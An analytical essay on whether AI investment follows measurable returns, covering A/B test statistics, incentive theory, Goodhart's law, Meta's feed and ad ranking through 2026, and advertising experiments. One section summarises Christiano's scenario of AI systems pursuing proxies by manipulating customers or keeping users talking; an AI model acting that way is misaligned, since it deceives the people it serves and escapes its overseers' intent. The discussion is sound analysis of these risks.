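# Engagement, Advertising and the Measurable Returns to AI: Where the Money Goes and What Systems Are Trained to Do

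## Why money might follow what can be measured

Businesses make money from artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways. A social network uses it to choose the posts and advertisements each person sees. A software firm uses it to write code, an employer buys an assistant for office staff, and companies such as OpenAI sell chatbots by subscription. These uses differ in how quickly and reliably whoever pays for the AI can measure its benefits. A social network can test a change to its ranking system on some of its users and know within weeks how much more they watched than the rest. An employer may still be unsure after a year whether the office assistant had any effect.

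The social network's gain is a measurable return, meaning the payer can attribute it to the AI system quickly and with little error. The office assistant, if it works, produces a diffuse benefit, spread over so many people, tasks or years that no single measurement shows much of it.

A familiar complaint about the technology industry starts from this difference. In a recent version, *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) argues that social media platforms optimise viewing time, clicks, shares and return visits, which are "easy to measure and easy to optimize", while their objective leaves out the user's long-term health and the quality of public debate. This is a position paper that uses the example to motivate a design for AI systems, and it has no data on where money goes or why.

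Taken apart, the complaint has three links:

1. Money goes to the uses of AI that have measurable returns.
2. Engagement (recorded user activity such as viewing time, clicks and return visits) and advertising have the most measurable returns.
3. Developers therefore train AI systems to raise engagement.

Each link in this argument can fail while the others hold. Investors may fund something whose return nobody can measure yet because they are optimistic or afraid of missing out. Returns on coding tools may be as measurable as returns on a feed, in which case money could follow measurement without going to engagement. Advertisers may know less about what their ads do than their dashboards suggest. And a company that earns all its revenue from engagement could still train its systems on something else, for example because a crude engagement target drives users away over a few years, or because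 a court forbids it.

### What an experiment can detect

Most measurements of returns come from A/B tests. A company gives a changed product to a randomly chosen group of users, leaves a second group with the old one, and compares the averages. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

How large is too large for luck? Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give the rule of thumb that both academics and companies use:

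n = 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome from one user to the next, and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The rule accepts a 5% chance of announcing an effect that does not exist, and it gives an 80% chance of catching a real effect of size δ. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up; the two numbers inside the bracket correspond to the 5% and the 80%.)

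Businesses think in percentages, so it helps to express both σ and δ as fractions of the average, as *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Najmi, 2016) does for experiments at Google. Suppose the standard deviation of viewing time equals the mean, so that a typical user's viewing time differs from the average by about as much as the average itself. Detecting a 5% change then takes 16/0.05², or 6,400 users per group. Detecting a 0.15% change takes 16/0.0015², or about 7.1 million per group. A platform with three billion users can run that second test on less than half a percent of them, and run many others at the same time.

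Most employers cannot run even the first. Take one with 500 people in comparable jobs, half of whom get an AI assistant. With 250 in each group, the smallest change in output that the employer can reliably detect is about 25%. If output varies only half as much from person to person, the figure is still around 13%. An assistant that made everyone 5% more productive would be an excellent purchase, and this employer would have no way of knowing. (This also assumes that the employer has a number for each person's output in the first place, which for most office work it does not.)

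Even large online services struggle to detect some changes. Najmi says these services can be "data-rich but information-poor" because the events they care about are often rare. If 5% of visits to a news site produce a comment, the standard deviation is 4.36 times the mean, and by the rule above, detecting a 1% change in commenting takes about three million visits per group. If one visitor in a thousand buys something, detecting a 1% change in purchases takes about 160 million. Changes in viewing time are therefore much easier to measure than changes in sales, even on the same platform with the same users, which is one reason not to treat engagement and advertising as the same thing.

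### Two projects that both return 5%

Suppose an investor is weighing two AI projects, each with a true return of 5%. Before seeing any evidence, the investor believes that projects of this sort return nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so that some help, some hurt and most do little. Each project is then tested, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for one and 10 for the other.

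The sensible way to read a noisy result is to pull it back towards what one believed beforehand, and to pull harder the noisier it is. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, a study of A/B testing at Amazon, writes the rule as

estimate = μ + σ²/(σ² + τ²) × (result − μ)

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the prior belief and τ is the error of the test. Let both tests come out exactly right, at 5%. For the precise one the multiplier is 25/25.25, and the investor's estimate is 4.95%. For the noisy one it is 25/125, and the estimate is 1%.

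If the investor funds only projects with an expected return of at least 3%, the precisely tested project gets funded almost every time. The noisily tested one needs a test result above 15%, which it will get by luck about one time in six. This happens without anyone being short-sighted or biased. Over many projects drawn from the same prior, about 27% of the precisely tested ones would clear the 3% bar, compared with about 9% of the noisily tested ones, although their true returns are alike.

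So investors can have good reasons to favour projects with measurable returns, but this result depends on their starting out sceptical. If the prior mean is 6% instead of 0, as it might be for someone excited about AI, the investor ends up with a higher estimate for the noisy project (5.8% against 5.01%), because its test is too weak to lower the estimate much. In a boom, investors may therefore favour projects whose returns are poorly measured.

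This argument also depends on returns being of ordinary size. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises a 2020 result by Azevedo and colleagues that when a few ideas pay off enormously, a firm does better to run many rough tests than a few precise ones. A firm looking for the next search engine gains little from measuring returns to within half a point, because a return of 100% is clear even with an error of 10 points.

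Organisations often skip the correction, and Kessler studies what happens when they do. Product teams at a company like Amazon choose which ideas to test, and they get credit for the measured effect of whatever launches. If the company doesn't correct the raw results, it rewards luck. A team can then gain by running more tests on fewer users each, because noisier results make it more likely that some idea will look very good by chance. In 2024 one customer-facing part of Amazon began scoring tests by the corrected estimate. Kessler compares the five months from September 2024 with the same months a year earlier. The number of tests fell by about 15% and their standard error by more than 30%, while the spread of true effects roughly doubled on the main metric (an imprecise figure) and rose by about 60% on a secondary one. Kessler estimates that the testing programme became about 60% more valuable,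 with less than half as many launches.

The rules for launching changed at the same time, so the shift cannot all be attributed to the new scoring, though a different part of Amazon that kept raw scores did not show it. The episode suggests that how a firm scores returns affects what its people attempt. But better measurement went together with bolder ideas, which does not fit well with the complaint about measurement. In Kessler's model, bad measurement favours small and safe ideas when people believe it too readily.

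### Paying for one task out of two

The investor chooses between projects, but someone also has to decide how to divide effort within each project, and economists have a standard model for that. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

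In the two-task form of the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). The school values both but sees only a noisy score for basic skills, x = t₁ + ε. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each point of x. Effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂), and the teacher chooses whatever mix is best for the teacher. The best bonus from the standpoint of school and teacher together is

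α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · v · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on each task. In the denominator, r is the teacher's aversion to risk and v is the variance of the noise in the score, so the bonus should be smaller when the test is noisier or the teacher is more risk-averse, as in the one-task models. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task makes the other harder.

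When the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and each unit of basic-skills effort that the bonus induces takes away C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on thinking skills. The school should pay only for the value left after subtracting this loss, which is the new numerator. Suppose a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1, and each extra unit on basic skills takes away half a unit on thinking skills. The numerator is then 0.5, half of what it would be if thinking skills did not matter. If a unit of effort on thinking skills is worth 2 instead, the numerator is zero, so the best bonus is zero even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

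Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a starker example. A homeowner hires a builder and cares about speed, which is easy to check, and attention to detail, which is not. The job is worthless without attention to detail. On a fixed fee, the builder will willingly work some hours and does not mind how they are divided between the two. With even a small bonus for speed, the builder would spend all those hours on speed, so the best bonus is again zero.

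In the model, an owner who values the uncounted task should avoid rewarding the counted one too strongly. This is closer to the reverse of what people sometimes cite the model as predicting, which is that organisations will push everyone towards whatever they can count. If a platform does reward engagement very strongly, the model implies that either the platform has misjudged its own interest or B₂ is small, meaning that the things engagement leaves out are worth little *to the platform*.

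Another problem with applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to machines is that a zero bonus works only if the agent does some work without one, as they explicitly assume people do. A ranking model trained from scratch learns nothing without a score to improve. (A chatbot is an intermediate case, since it learns a good deal from ordinary text before anyone rewards it for pleasing users.) The owner of a ranking model would have to use the other remedies that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, such as restricting what the agent may do, or giving the easily measured tasks to one agent and the rest to another.

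### Capture, scale and ease of deployment

Suppose that money does pile up in feeds and advertising. Measurability would explain it, but so would at least three other things.

One factor is capture, meaning how much of the value a system creates becomes income for its owner. If an assistant saves an office worker an hour, the worker may just have a quieter afternoon, and the employer is no richer even if it can measure the hour saved. The owner of a feed, by contrast, sells the extra minutes people spend on it to advertisers. Capture is easy to confuse with measurability because the owner's accounts leave out both benefits that nobody measures and benefits that go to someone else. A better experiment can measure a benefit that was missed, but it can't turn someone else's benefit into income for the owner.

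Capture can even substitute for measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast food, where McDonald's and Burger King at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. After royalties, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales. Managers of company-owned restaurants did nearly the same job but typically got no explicit bonus based on sales or profit. The proposed explanation is that franchisees have an ownership stake in the restaurant's future as well as its current sales, so they will look after the kitchen and the regular customers even if nobody measures how well they do it. That makes it safe to give them a strong incentive to sell. A salaried manager with the same incentive might let the restaurant deteriorate.

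Like the franchisee, a platform owns its users' trust and their habit of coming back, so it has reason to protect both even when a two-week test doesn't detect the damage. But even if the platform measured a teenager's sleep to the minute, its income would not change unless users left or a law intervened.

Scale is the next rival explanation. Najmi observes that an online service pays almost nothing to serve one more user, so nearly all the revenue from growth becomes profit. If a service has revenue of 100 and costs of 80, a 1% rise in revenue at no extra cost raises profit by 5%. A large enough platform would want its 0.15% improvements even if it could measure them only roughly, while a small firm would not pay an engineer to find them even if it could measure them precisely. Scale and measurability are hard to separate in practice, because having billions of users makes a tiny gain both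 valuable and detectable.

AI is also easier to deploy in a feed than in an office. A feed is already software that logs every click, and engineers can swap one model for another without asking anybody to work differently. An AI office assistant has to connect to old records and fit in with people's routines.

The most direct evidence that buyers prefer what they can measure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT's Project NANDA of how companies use generative AI. The study asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 among business functions. Sales and marketing received the most, about 50% according to one passage and 70% according to another. The study says this was partly because sales and marketing are visible and partly because their outcomes "can be measured easily", using metrics such as the number of product demonstrations or the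 time taken to answer an email. A procurement executive at a drug company described the opposite problem, asking how to justify to the chief executive a tool that only helps a team work faster.

This evidence is thin, because the money was hypothetical and the interviews covered only 52 organisations. Fortune (2025) reported that the same study found the best returns in the back office, where companies ended outsourcing contracts and spent less on outside agencies. Those savings show up in invoices and are very easy to measure, so if executives really were neglecting them, difficulty of measurement cannot be the whole reason. Challapally and colleagues blame stalled projects mainly on tools that do not learn or fit existing work, which is a deployment problem. They also found that manufacturers and healthcare providers put little into sales and marketing. The study supports visibility and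 convenience as explanations for where the money goes at least as well as it supports measurability.

### When the measure becomes the goal

Building a machine to maximise what one can measure goes a step further than paying for it. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general pattern as a metric that at first helps to improve a system, until people have optimised for it so much that further optimisation achieves nothing or does harm.

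They distinguish four ways this happens, and engagement, as a proxy for what users value, is open to all of them. First, picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest, which was the problem with raw scoring in Kessler's model. Second, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range may break at the extremes. A person who watches for an hour probably likes the programme more than one who leaves after a minute, but that tells us little about someone still watching at four in the morning. Third, the measure and the goal may only share a cause, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Fourth, once other people know what the measure is, they adapt their behaviour to raise it, as publishers do when they write headlines for clicks.

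In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), builds a much larger argument on this idea. He compares getting Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for her. To get Bob's vote, one can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever will persuade him. Trial and error doesn't help with the second task, because no experiment can show in time whether Alice's victory would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. Lowering reported crime differs from preventing crime in the same way, as does raising people's stated satisfaction from helping them live well.

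Institutions already lean towards the measurable side of each pair. Christiano's main premise is that machine learning "will widen the gap", because it can try far more strategies and search far larger spaces of possible actions than people can. If that goes on long enough, the proxies stop tracking what they stood for, so that companies profit by manipulating customers and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.

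Machine learning clearly helps people pursue goals they can measure, but it needs plenty of fast feedback, so measurability alone is not enough. A country's economic output is easy enough to measure, for example, but the figure comes out four times a year, and a few hundred numbers are far too few to train a large model on. Engagement provides enough feedback, as do chess and computer programs that either pass their tests or fail them. Machine learning therefore widens the gap in favor of goals with plenty of fast feedback, and engagement is only one of these.

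Cheap testing can also leave a company without even the gains it measures. In Kessler's model, if a company rewards raw results and the cost of running a test falls towards zero, teams run as many tests as they can on the least ambitious ideas, and precision vanishes. Kessler expects automation and AI to push companies in that direction.

The more serious doubt is that a system may learn skills where feedback is quick and then use them where it is slow. A chatbot that has learned to summarise, argue and check facts could help Bob, even though nobody ever scored it on how he felt about his country ten years later. If abilities carry over in this way, the gap need not widen. But aims might not carry over with them. A developer could end up with a system that reasons very well about Bob's situation and uses that reasoning to keep him talking. Which of these happens is an empirical question,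 and the answer may well differ between training methods.

In the discussion under the post, Christiano said the median outcome was that people solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe, and did not offer the story as a forecast. Carl Shulman, another participant, thought the halfway condition was unstable. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo most of the damage, including the click-maximising manipulation on Facebook, and that people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything.

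Finally, developers who want a good result on one measure may do better by training on another. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tests this on chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A common practice is to build that weighting into the score the model learns from. The paper compares this with training on an unweighted score and applying the weighting to the model's predictions afterwards. Unweighted training did better on the weighted measure at every stage and in every run. Heavy weighting inflates all the predictions of pneumonia, so the model's score improves little when it learns to tell doubtful cases apart. Unweighted training also did better on an image-recognition task.

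Neither task is a social media feed, so the result may not apply to feeds. If it does, even an owner who cares only about engagement would do best to train a model only to predict what people will do, and then score those predictions with a formula that favors engagement. Staff could then change the formula without retraining the model.

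## Meta's feeds and ads: from a better model to a revenue figure

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, ranks its feeds roughly as follows: models make predictions about each post, and a later step turns the predictions into a score. Almost all of the company's revenue comes from advertising. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), ads brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The complaint about measurable returns should therefore apply to Meta if it applies to any company.

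In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in July, finance chief Susan Li said the company's revenue depends on two factors: its "ability to deliver engaging experiences for our community" and its "effectiveness at monetizing that engagement over time". AI can raise revenue through either one, by keeping people in the apps longer or by making each ad they see worth more.

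### From a prediction to a longer visit

Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes how Instagram picks the next short video, or Reel. The system first gathers candidates, such as Reels from accounts the user follows or Reels similar to those the user recently engaged with. A small model that uses little compute cuts these to about 100, using signals such as a video's length and how well it matches what the user tends to interact with. Other checks remove videos that may break Meta's rules. Further models make predictions about the remaining videos, and the system scores each one for relevance and ranks them. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes the same steps, with a shortlist of 10 to 100.

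Meta describes the predictions as being about what a user will find "most relevant and valuable". Meta can't log value, so a model has to learn from things it can log, such as how long people watch and what they share. In an invented example, the score is the predicted viewing time in seconds plus 300 times the probability of a share. A video with a predicted 20 seconds of viewing and a 1% chance of a share scores 23. One with 12 seconds and a 5% chance scores 27, so it goes first. If the multiplier were 100, the scores would be 21 and 17, and the order would flip even though the predictions were the same. The multiplier reflects someone's judgment of how much a share is worth.

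The weakness of scoring videos one at a time is that five nearly identical cooking videos may each score well. Instagram has since moved to a model that ranks a whole sequence of Reels together. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, quotes Li as saying that the third quarter's ranking launches, helped by this change and more detailed viewing data, raised time spent on Reels by over 4%.

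Figures like that one presumably come from A/B tests. The clearest case is a Reels release that Li described in July as Meta's largest single ranking improvement. It combined faster computation with a new design that uses more of each person's history, and it raised the number of Instagram sessions by 15 basis points, or 0.15%. Li did not describe the experiment, but normal week-to-week variation would hide a change that small, so Meta could hardly have detected it without comparing users with and without the new model. By the earlier calculation, such a test needs millions of people in each group, and Instagram has enough users for this, with two billion a day.

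A gain of 0.15% looks feeble for a record. Ranking changes in the first quarter of 2026 raised time on Reels by 10%, according to Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). But that figure covers a whole quarter's changes, and it counts minutes instead of visits. A better ranking can keep someone who is already watching, whereas to raise sessions it has to bring people back to the app more often, which is probably harder. Li said the July release was particularly strong in time spent and in reshares, without giving numbers for either. (The boast also attracted attention of another kind: TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) set it beside the lawsuits over addiction.)

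Small gains also add up. Forty releases worth 0.15% each would raise sessions by about 6.2% if their effects did not overlap or wear off. A two-week test can't establish either condition.

### From a longer visit to a dearer ad

More time in the app makes room for more ads. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said that improvements that quarter had raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7%. The result was the largest quarterly revenue effect from Facebook product launches in two years. Li gave no dollar figure, but this is an unusually direct link between engagement and revenue.

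Meta can also show more ads in the same amount of time, or move ads to moments when people are more receptive. Meta reported that in the second half of 2025, moving ads between users and between sessions on Facebook earned nearly four times as much as increasing the number of ads. So a good deal of the money came from predicting when somebody would respond to an ad, which requires no extra viewing.

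The price of an ad depends on predictions too. Suppose a shop will pay $20 for a sale, and 0.8% of the people who see its ad buy something. Each showing is worth 16 cents to the shop. If a better model targets the ad more accurately and 1% of viewers buy, each showing is worth 20 cents, and Meta can charge up to 25% more without raising the shop's cost per sale. How much of the gain Meta keeps depends on how hard advertisers bid against one another.

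Meta uses several models to choose an ad. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, describes Andromeda, which handles the first stage by finding possible matches between businesses and users. A larger model, GEM (the Generative Ads Recommendation Model), uses each person's history with ads to identify the most relevant ones. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Li explained that GEM costs too much to run every time someone opens an app, so engineers use it to train smaller models that run instead.

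Meta does run a large model live in some cases. Its Adaptive Ranking Model sends a request to a model that uses more computing power when a conversion looks more likely. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or an app installation, that follows an ad. The system therefore allocates computing power to each request according to its expected measurable return. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta extended the system to conversions outside its own apps and credited this with a 1.6% rise in conversion rates across the main parts of Facebook and Instagram.

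The largest reported gain came in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited GEM, and models that analyse a person's ordinary activity and ad activity side by side, with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. If both figures refer to the same ads and the same baseline, conversions per click rose by about 7%, which would mean that the models were finding people who were more likely to convert after clicking, as well as more likely to click.

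The 15.7% is hard to translate into revenue, however. Li had warned in October 2025 that conversions are "a complex metric", because advertisers pursue many kinds with different values. An app installation and the sale of a sofa each count as one conversion. Meta therefore also tracks conversions weighted by value, but Li did not say that the 15.7% was weighted. A recorded conversion also does not prove that the ad caused the purchase, a problem that advertisers have studied with their own experiments.

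In July 2026, revenue was passing through Meta's automated ad tools, called Advantage+, at an annual rate of over $75 billion, up from $60 billion the previous October. That was nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue at the time, but it includes money advertisers would have spent anyway on ads they set up by hand. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants to automate much more of the process. In October 2025 he described a future in which an advertiser supplies an objective and a bank account and the AI does everything else, including making the videos.

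Even modest gains are worth having at Meta's size, since one per cent of its advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $594 million. Li told investors the same about improvements of a few basis points, which supports scale as an explanation for where the money goes.

### Why 27% growth is not a 27% return

Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown (impressions) multiplied by the average price per ad. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's impressions rose by 14% from a year earlier and its prices by 12%. Since 1.14 × 1.12 = 1.277, revenue should have grown by about 27.7%, and Meta reported 27%. The same calculation matches the reported growth in the quarters before and after, within rounding.

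| Quarter | Impressions | Price per ad | The two combined | Reported ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +14% | +10% | +25.4% | +26% |
| Q4 2025 | +18% | +6% | +25.1% | +24% |
| Q1 2026 | +19% | +12% | +33.3% | +33% |
| Q2 2026 | +14% | +12% | +27.7% | +27% |
| Q3 2026 | +10% | +14% | +25.4% | +26% |

The arithmetic works by definition and would work even if Meta had changed none of its models. The two columns can't be read as separate measures of Li's two factors, engagement and better ad prediction, because Li's own explanations include other causes. Impressions rose partly because Meta had more users and showed more ads per visit. Prices rose partly because the economy was stronger than a year before and partly because of exchange rates, while low-priced ads in poorer regions and in newer parts of the apps pulled the average down.

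Some of these causes can be quantified. Meta (2026) reported that 3% more people used its apps each day in June 2026 than a year earlier, so impressions per daily user rose by about 11%, and part of that increase came from showing more ads. Exchange rates added one percentage point to advertising growth in the second quarter and four points in the first, when growth was 33%, or 29% at constant exchange rates.

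Instagram's time spent grew by double digits over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Li attributed most of this to better recommendations, which is plausible given the test results, but the growth figure alone can't show this. Zuckerberg was less careful on the same call, saying that Meta's ad revenue was growing by more dollars than any other company's, "so these AI investments are paying off". Fast growth could reflect a large return on AI, or a moderate return and a good year for advertising. Showing that the investments are paying off also requires comparing the gain with their cost.

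A better measurement would keep a small random group of users on last year's models for a whole year and compare them with everyone else. That should work well for time spent, but less well for ads, because advertisers have budgets. If an advertiser will spend $1,000 this week regardless, and one of two equally large groups of users gets a better ad model, $600 might go to ads for that group and $400 to ads for the other. The test would show a 50% gain in revenue, although Meta collected $1,000 either way. Splitting the budget between the groups beforehand removes this error, but it still doesn't show whether the advertiser would respond to better results by spending more next month. That response matters most for Meta's revenue, and it takes longer to measure than a change in clicks.

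### Where language models come in

Until recently, Meta's recommenders learned mostly from patterns in who engaged with what. Such a system may represent a post only by an identification number, which provides almost no information if nobody has interacted with the post yet. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, can analyze the post's content.

By July 2026 an LLM was labelling every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram on dimensions from topic to tone. Meta uses these labels both to rank posts and to enforce its content rules. It had also begun to classify and summarise videos with Muse, its own family of general-purpose models, and Li called the early results positive. The labels should help most with new posts, and Instagram has been recommending newer material. Hutchinson reported that almost 45% of the Reels it recommended in the third quarter of 2026 were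 less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points from the previous quarter. But Meta has also made its ranking models faster at picking up new posts, so the language models don't account for all of the increase.

In advertising, language models now play a more direct part in choosing which ad a person sees. The Generative Recommender, which Meta introduced in the second quarter of 2026, predicts the best ad for a person from the content of ads and the person's preferences together, rather than scoring every possible ad separately. Meta put the first model of this type into the retrieval stage, which produces the list of candidate ads. Li reported "notable improvements" there but gave no figure. Separately, early pilots that used LLMs to understand users' preferences raised conversions inside advertisers' apps by 1% on Instagram. Hutchinson relays Meta's later statement that GenRecs,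 apparently the same system, can find an audience even for a new ad that few people have engaged with.

A third use is in engineering, where agents built on LLMs judge content quality, detect trends and test ranking changes. Li said more launches came from these agents in the first half of 2026. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li said the company was working towards agents that improve the recommendation system on their own. Using agents makes each experiment cheaper, which backfires in Kessler's model if a company rewards raw test results.

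### What the models learn to predict

Meta's most ambitious project would replace much of this machinery. In July 2026 Li announced, as a first research milestone, that the company had continued pre-training a large model on recommendation data and had seen "healthy scaling laws". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. A scaling law is a regular relationship between a model's error and the amount of data and computing power used to train it, so a healthy one suggests that a bigger model would do predictably better.

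Li did not state the training target, but described on the follow-up call the system that Meta hopes to reach. It would give each post a "semantic ID", a short code that carries information about the content, in place of an arbitrary number. A single model would then produce codes for what to show a person next, much as a language model produces the next word, and software would match the codes to actual posts or ads. Training a language model means making the following quantity as small as possible:

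loss = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

For text, each x is a word or part of a word, and p is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. If Meta follows the analogy closely, each x would be a piece of someone's history in the apps, such as a code for a video or a record of how long the person watched it. The model would do well by correctly predicting the next piece.

The target is accurate prediction, which a model can achieve perfectly without trying to keep anyone watching. If a user tends to close the app after the third quarrelsome video, the model should learn to predict that too. Engagement enters through the data, which include only recorded activity, and more importantly through the choice of which models to launch. When Meta describes its launches, it cites sessions, viewing time, clicks and conversions. A company that tries many models and keeps those that lengthen visits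 will end up with a feed that is good at lengthening visits, even if each model learned only to predict. This is the trial and error in Christiano's example of getting Bob's vote.

So the third link in the complaint, that developers train AI systems to raise engagement, is true of Meta's feeds as whole systems and less clearly true of the models inside them. The planned design might remove the distinction between the two. At present, prediction and scoring are separate steps, so staff could in principle change the scoring without changing the predictions. A model that directly produces the next item has no separate scoring step unless engineers add one, so they may have to decide what to favour when they train it. Li said that the work was still in early validation and that Meta would first ship components of it alongside the existing system.

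Zuckerberg describes the purpose differently. In April 2026 he said that the new models would let Meta understand what people care about and are trying to accomplish, instead of only the statistics of who engages with what. The products show some signs of this. Instagram's "Your Algo" page lets users write instructions for their recommendations in ordinary language, and Facebook's "Shape Your Feed" is similar. But as evidence that the Facebook feature was working, Li cited a retention rate of over 80% among people who used it. That rate is compatible with people getting what they asked for, but Meta would need a different measurement, such as asking them, to know whether they did.

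Muse is separate from the recommenders. It comes from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI laboratory, and a version called Muse Spark runs the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Inside the ranking systems, Muse reportedly describes content, and a model can label a video as a cooking lesson without having been trained to hold people's attention. Engagement is harder to rule out as a training goal for the chatbot. Meta said that tests before the launch showed "meaningful engagement gains" that accelerated with each new iteration of Muse Spark, and that sessions per user rose by a double-digit percentage after the launch.

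This shows that Meta tracked engagement while it developed the model, but not that engagement was part of the reward, the score that training tries to raise. Better answers would also bring people back. Zuckerberg explained the pattern this way in October 2025, saying that people use the assistant more as the company improves its models "in ways that we think make them better". But if Meta chose between versions of Muse partly by how much people used them, that choice would push the model somewhat towards engagement, as it does with the feeds.

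### The spending that goes to the laboratory

On the same October 2025 call, Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Li for early, quantifiable signs from A/B tests that would justify Meta's capital expenditure (its spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and chips). Li replied that spending would grow in 2026 in all three main areas: the Superintelligence Labs, the "core AI" behind feeds and ads, and everything other than AI. The Labs' needs were "growing the most". The evidence Li then gave was all about ads. Li said that the previous year's investments in ranking had paid off and that conversions weighted by value were growing faster than impressions. Li reported nothing comparable for the Labs. When another analyst asked about profit margins on the new AI products, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know.

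This fits poorly with the first link in the complaint, that money goes to the uses with measurable returns. Li gave no amounts, and "growing the most" could mean the largest increase in dollars or the fastest in percentage terms. On either reading, Meta planned its biggest increase for the activity whose return it was least able to show. Zuckerberg said that Meta was running its apps and ads business in a "compute-starved state" because it was diverting so much computing power to future projects. By Meta's own account, then, it left some profitable uses of computing power in feeds and ads unfunded.

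Meta's capital expenditure rose from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion a year later, which Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, describes as nearly doubling. Meta (2026) reported that over the same year revenue rose by 26%, costs rose by 68% and operating income fell by 37% to $13.0 billion. Legal settlements, including one over young users' safety, account for some of the extra cost, and the data centres serve the feeds as well as the laboratory. Still, Meta would not have spent this much if it cared only about returns it could demonstrate quickly.

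The first link holds up much better within the advertising business. Li said that each year teams propose investments in staff and computing power that they expect to raise revenue, and Meta checks during the following year whether they have paid off. The laboratory's funding, by contrast, seems to rest on something closer to the optimistic prior in the earlier example of two projects, where a weak test barely lowers an enthusiast's estimate. Investors have kept asking for more evidence. In July 2026 Nowak asked which of the new products would first show a "quantifiable material" return on capital, and Zuckerberg answered that he expected meaningful growth in all of them.

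Besides supplying most of the cash, feeds and ads make the laboratory's spending less risky by giving its equipment a second use with a known return. Zuckerberg defended building so much so early by arguing that if very advanced AI takes longer than he hopes, Meta can use the spare computing power to improve recommendations and ads, where it knows how to make money from it. By July 2026 he could add that other companies were offering to rent Meta's capacity for well over what it had paid. The protection is only partial, because Meta can move chips from the laboratory to the feeds but can't recover what it has paid the AI researchers it hired. Li has repeatedly listed their pay among the main causes of rising costs.

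## Advertising experiments: how well the return on an ad is known

Meta knows exactly how much an advertiser has paid it. The advertiser needs to know the incremental return, which counts only the sales that would not have happened without the ads. Meta's reported gains in conversions don't measure this, because they can include purchases that customers had already decided to make. The return on advertising may therefore be measurable for the company that sells the ads but very uncertain for the companies that buy them.

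An advertiser can best measure the return on its ads by withholding them from a random group of people and comparing that group's purchases with those of people who still get the ads.

### Looking for 35 cents

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, collected 25 such experiments, which large American retailers and financial firms had run with Yahoo. Together the campaigns cost $2.8 million. The return on a campaign is

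ROI = (β × m − c) / c

where β is the extra sales per person, m is the share of each sale that the firm keeps as gross profit, and c is the cost of the ads per person.

Their typical retail campaign costs 14 cents per person and lasts about two weeks, and the retailer keeps half of each sale. To return 25%, the ads must bring in 17.5 cents of profit per person, which takes 35 cents of extra sales. The average person spends $7 with the retailer over the period, so the ads have to raise sales by 5%. That increase is hard to detect because most people buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars, which makes the standard deviation of spending $75.

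The expected t-statistic, which is the effect divided by its standard error, is

t = √(N/2) × β/σ

with N people in each group. For a million people per group it is 3.3, well above the 1.65 that Lewis and Rao require for a positive finding. For 100,000 per group it is 1.04, and the experiment would miss this very profitable campaign 74% of the time.

Two million people are therefore enough to show that the ads had some effect, but showing that they were worth the money is much harder. The campaign breaks even at 28 cents of extra sales, so the advertiser has to tell 35 cents from 28. By the sample-size rule given earlier, that takes 16 × 75²/0.07², or about 18 million people per group. Telling a 10% return from zero means detecting a difference of 2.8 cents, which takes about 115 million people per group, and the two groups together would include most of the population of the United States.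 With only a million people per group, an experiment whose estimate exactly matched the true return of 25% would have a 95% confidence interval from about −49% to +99%.

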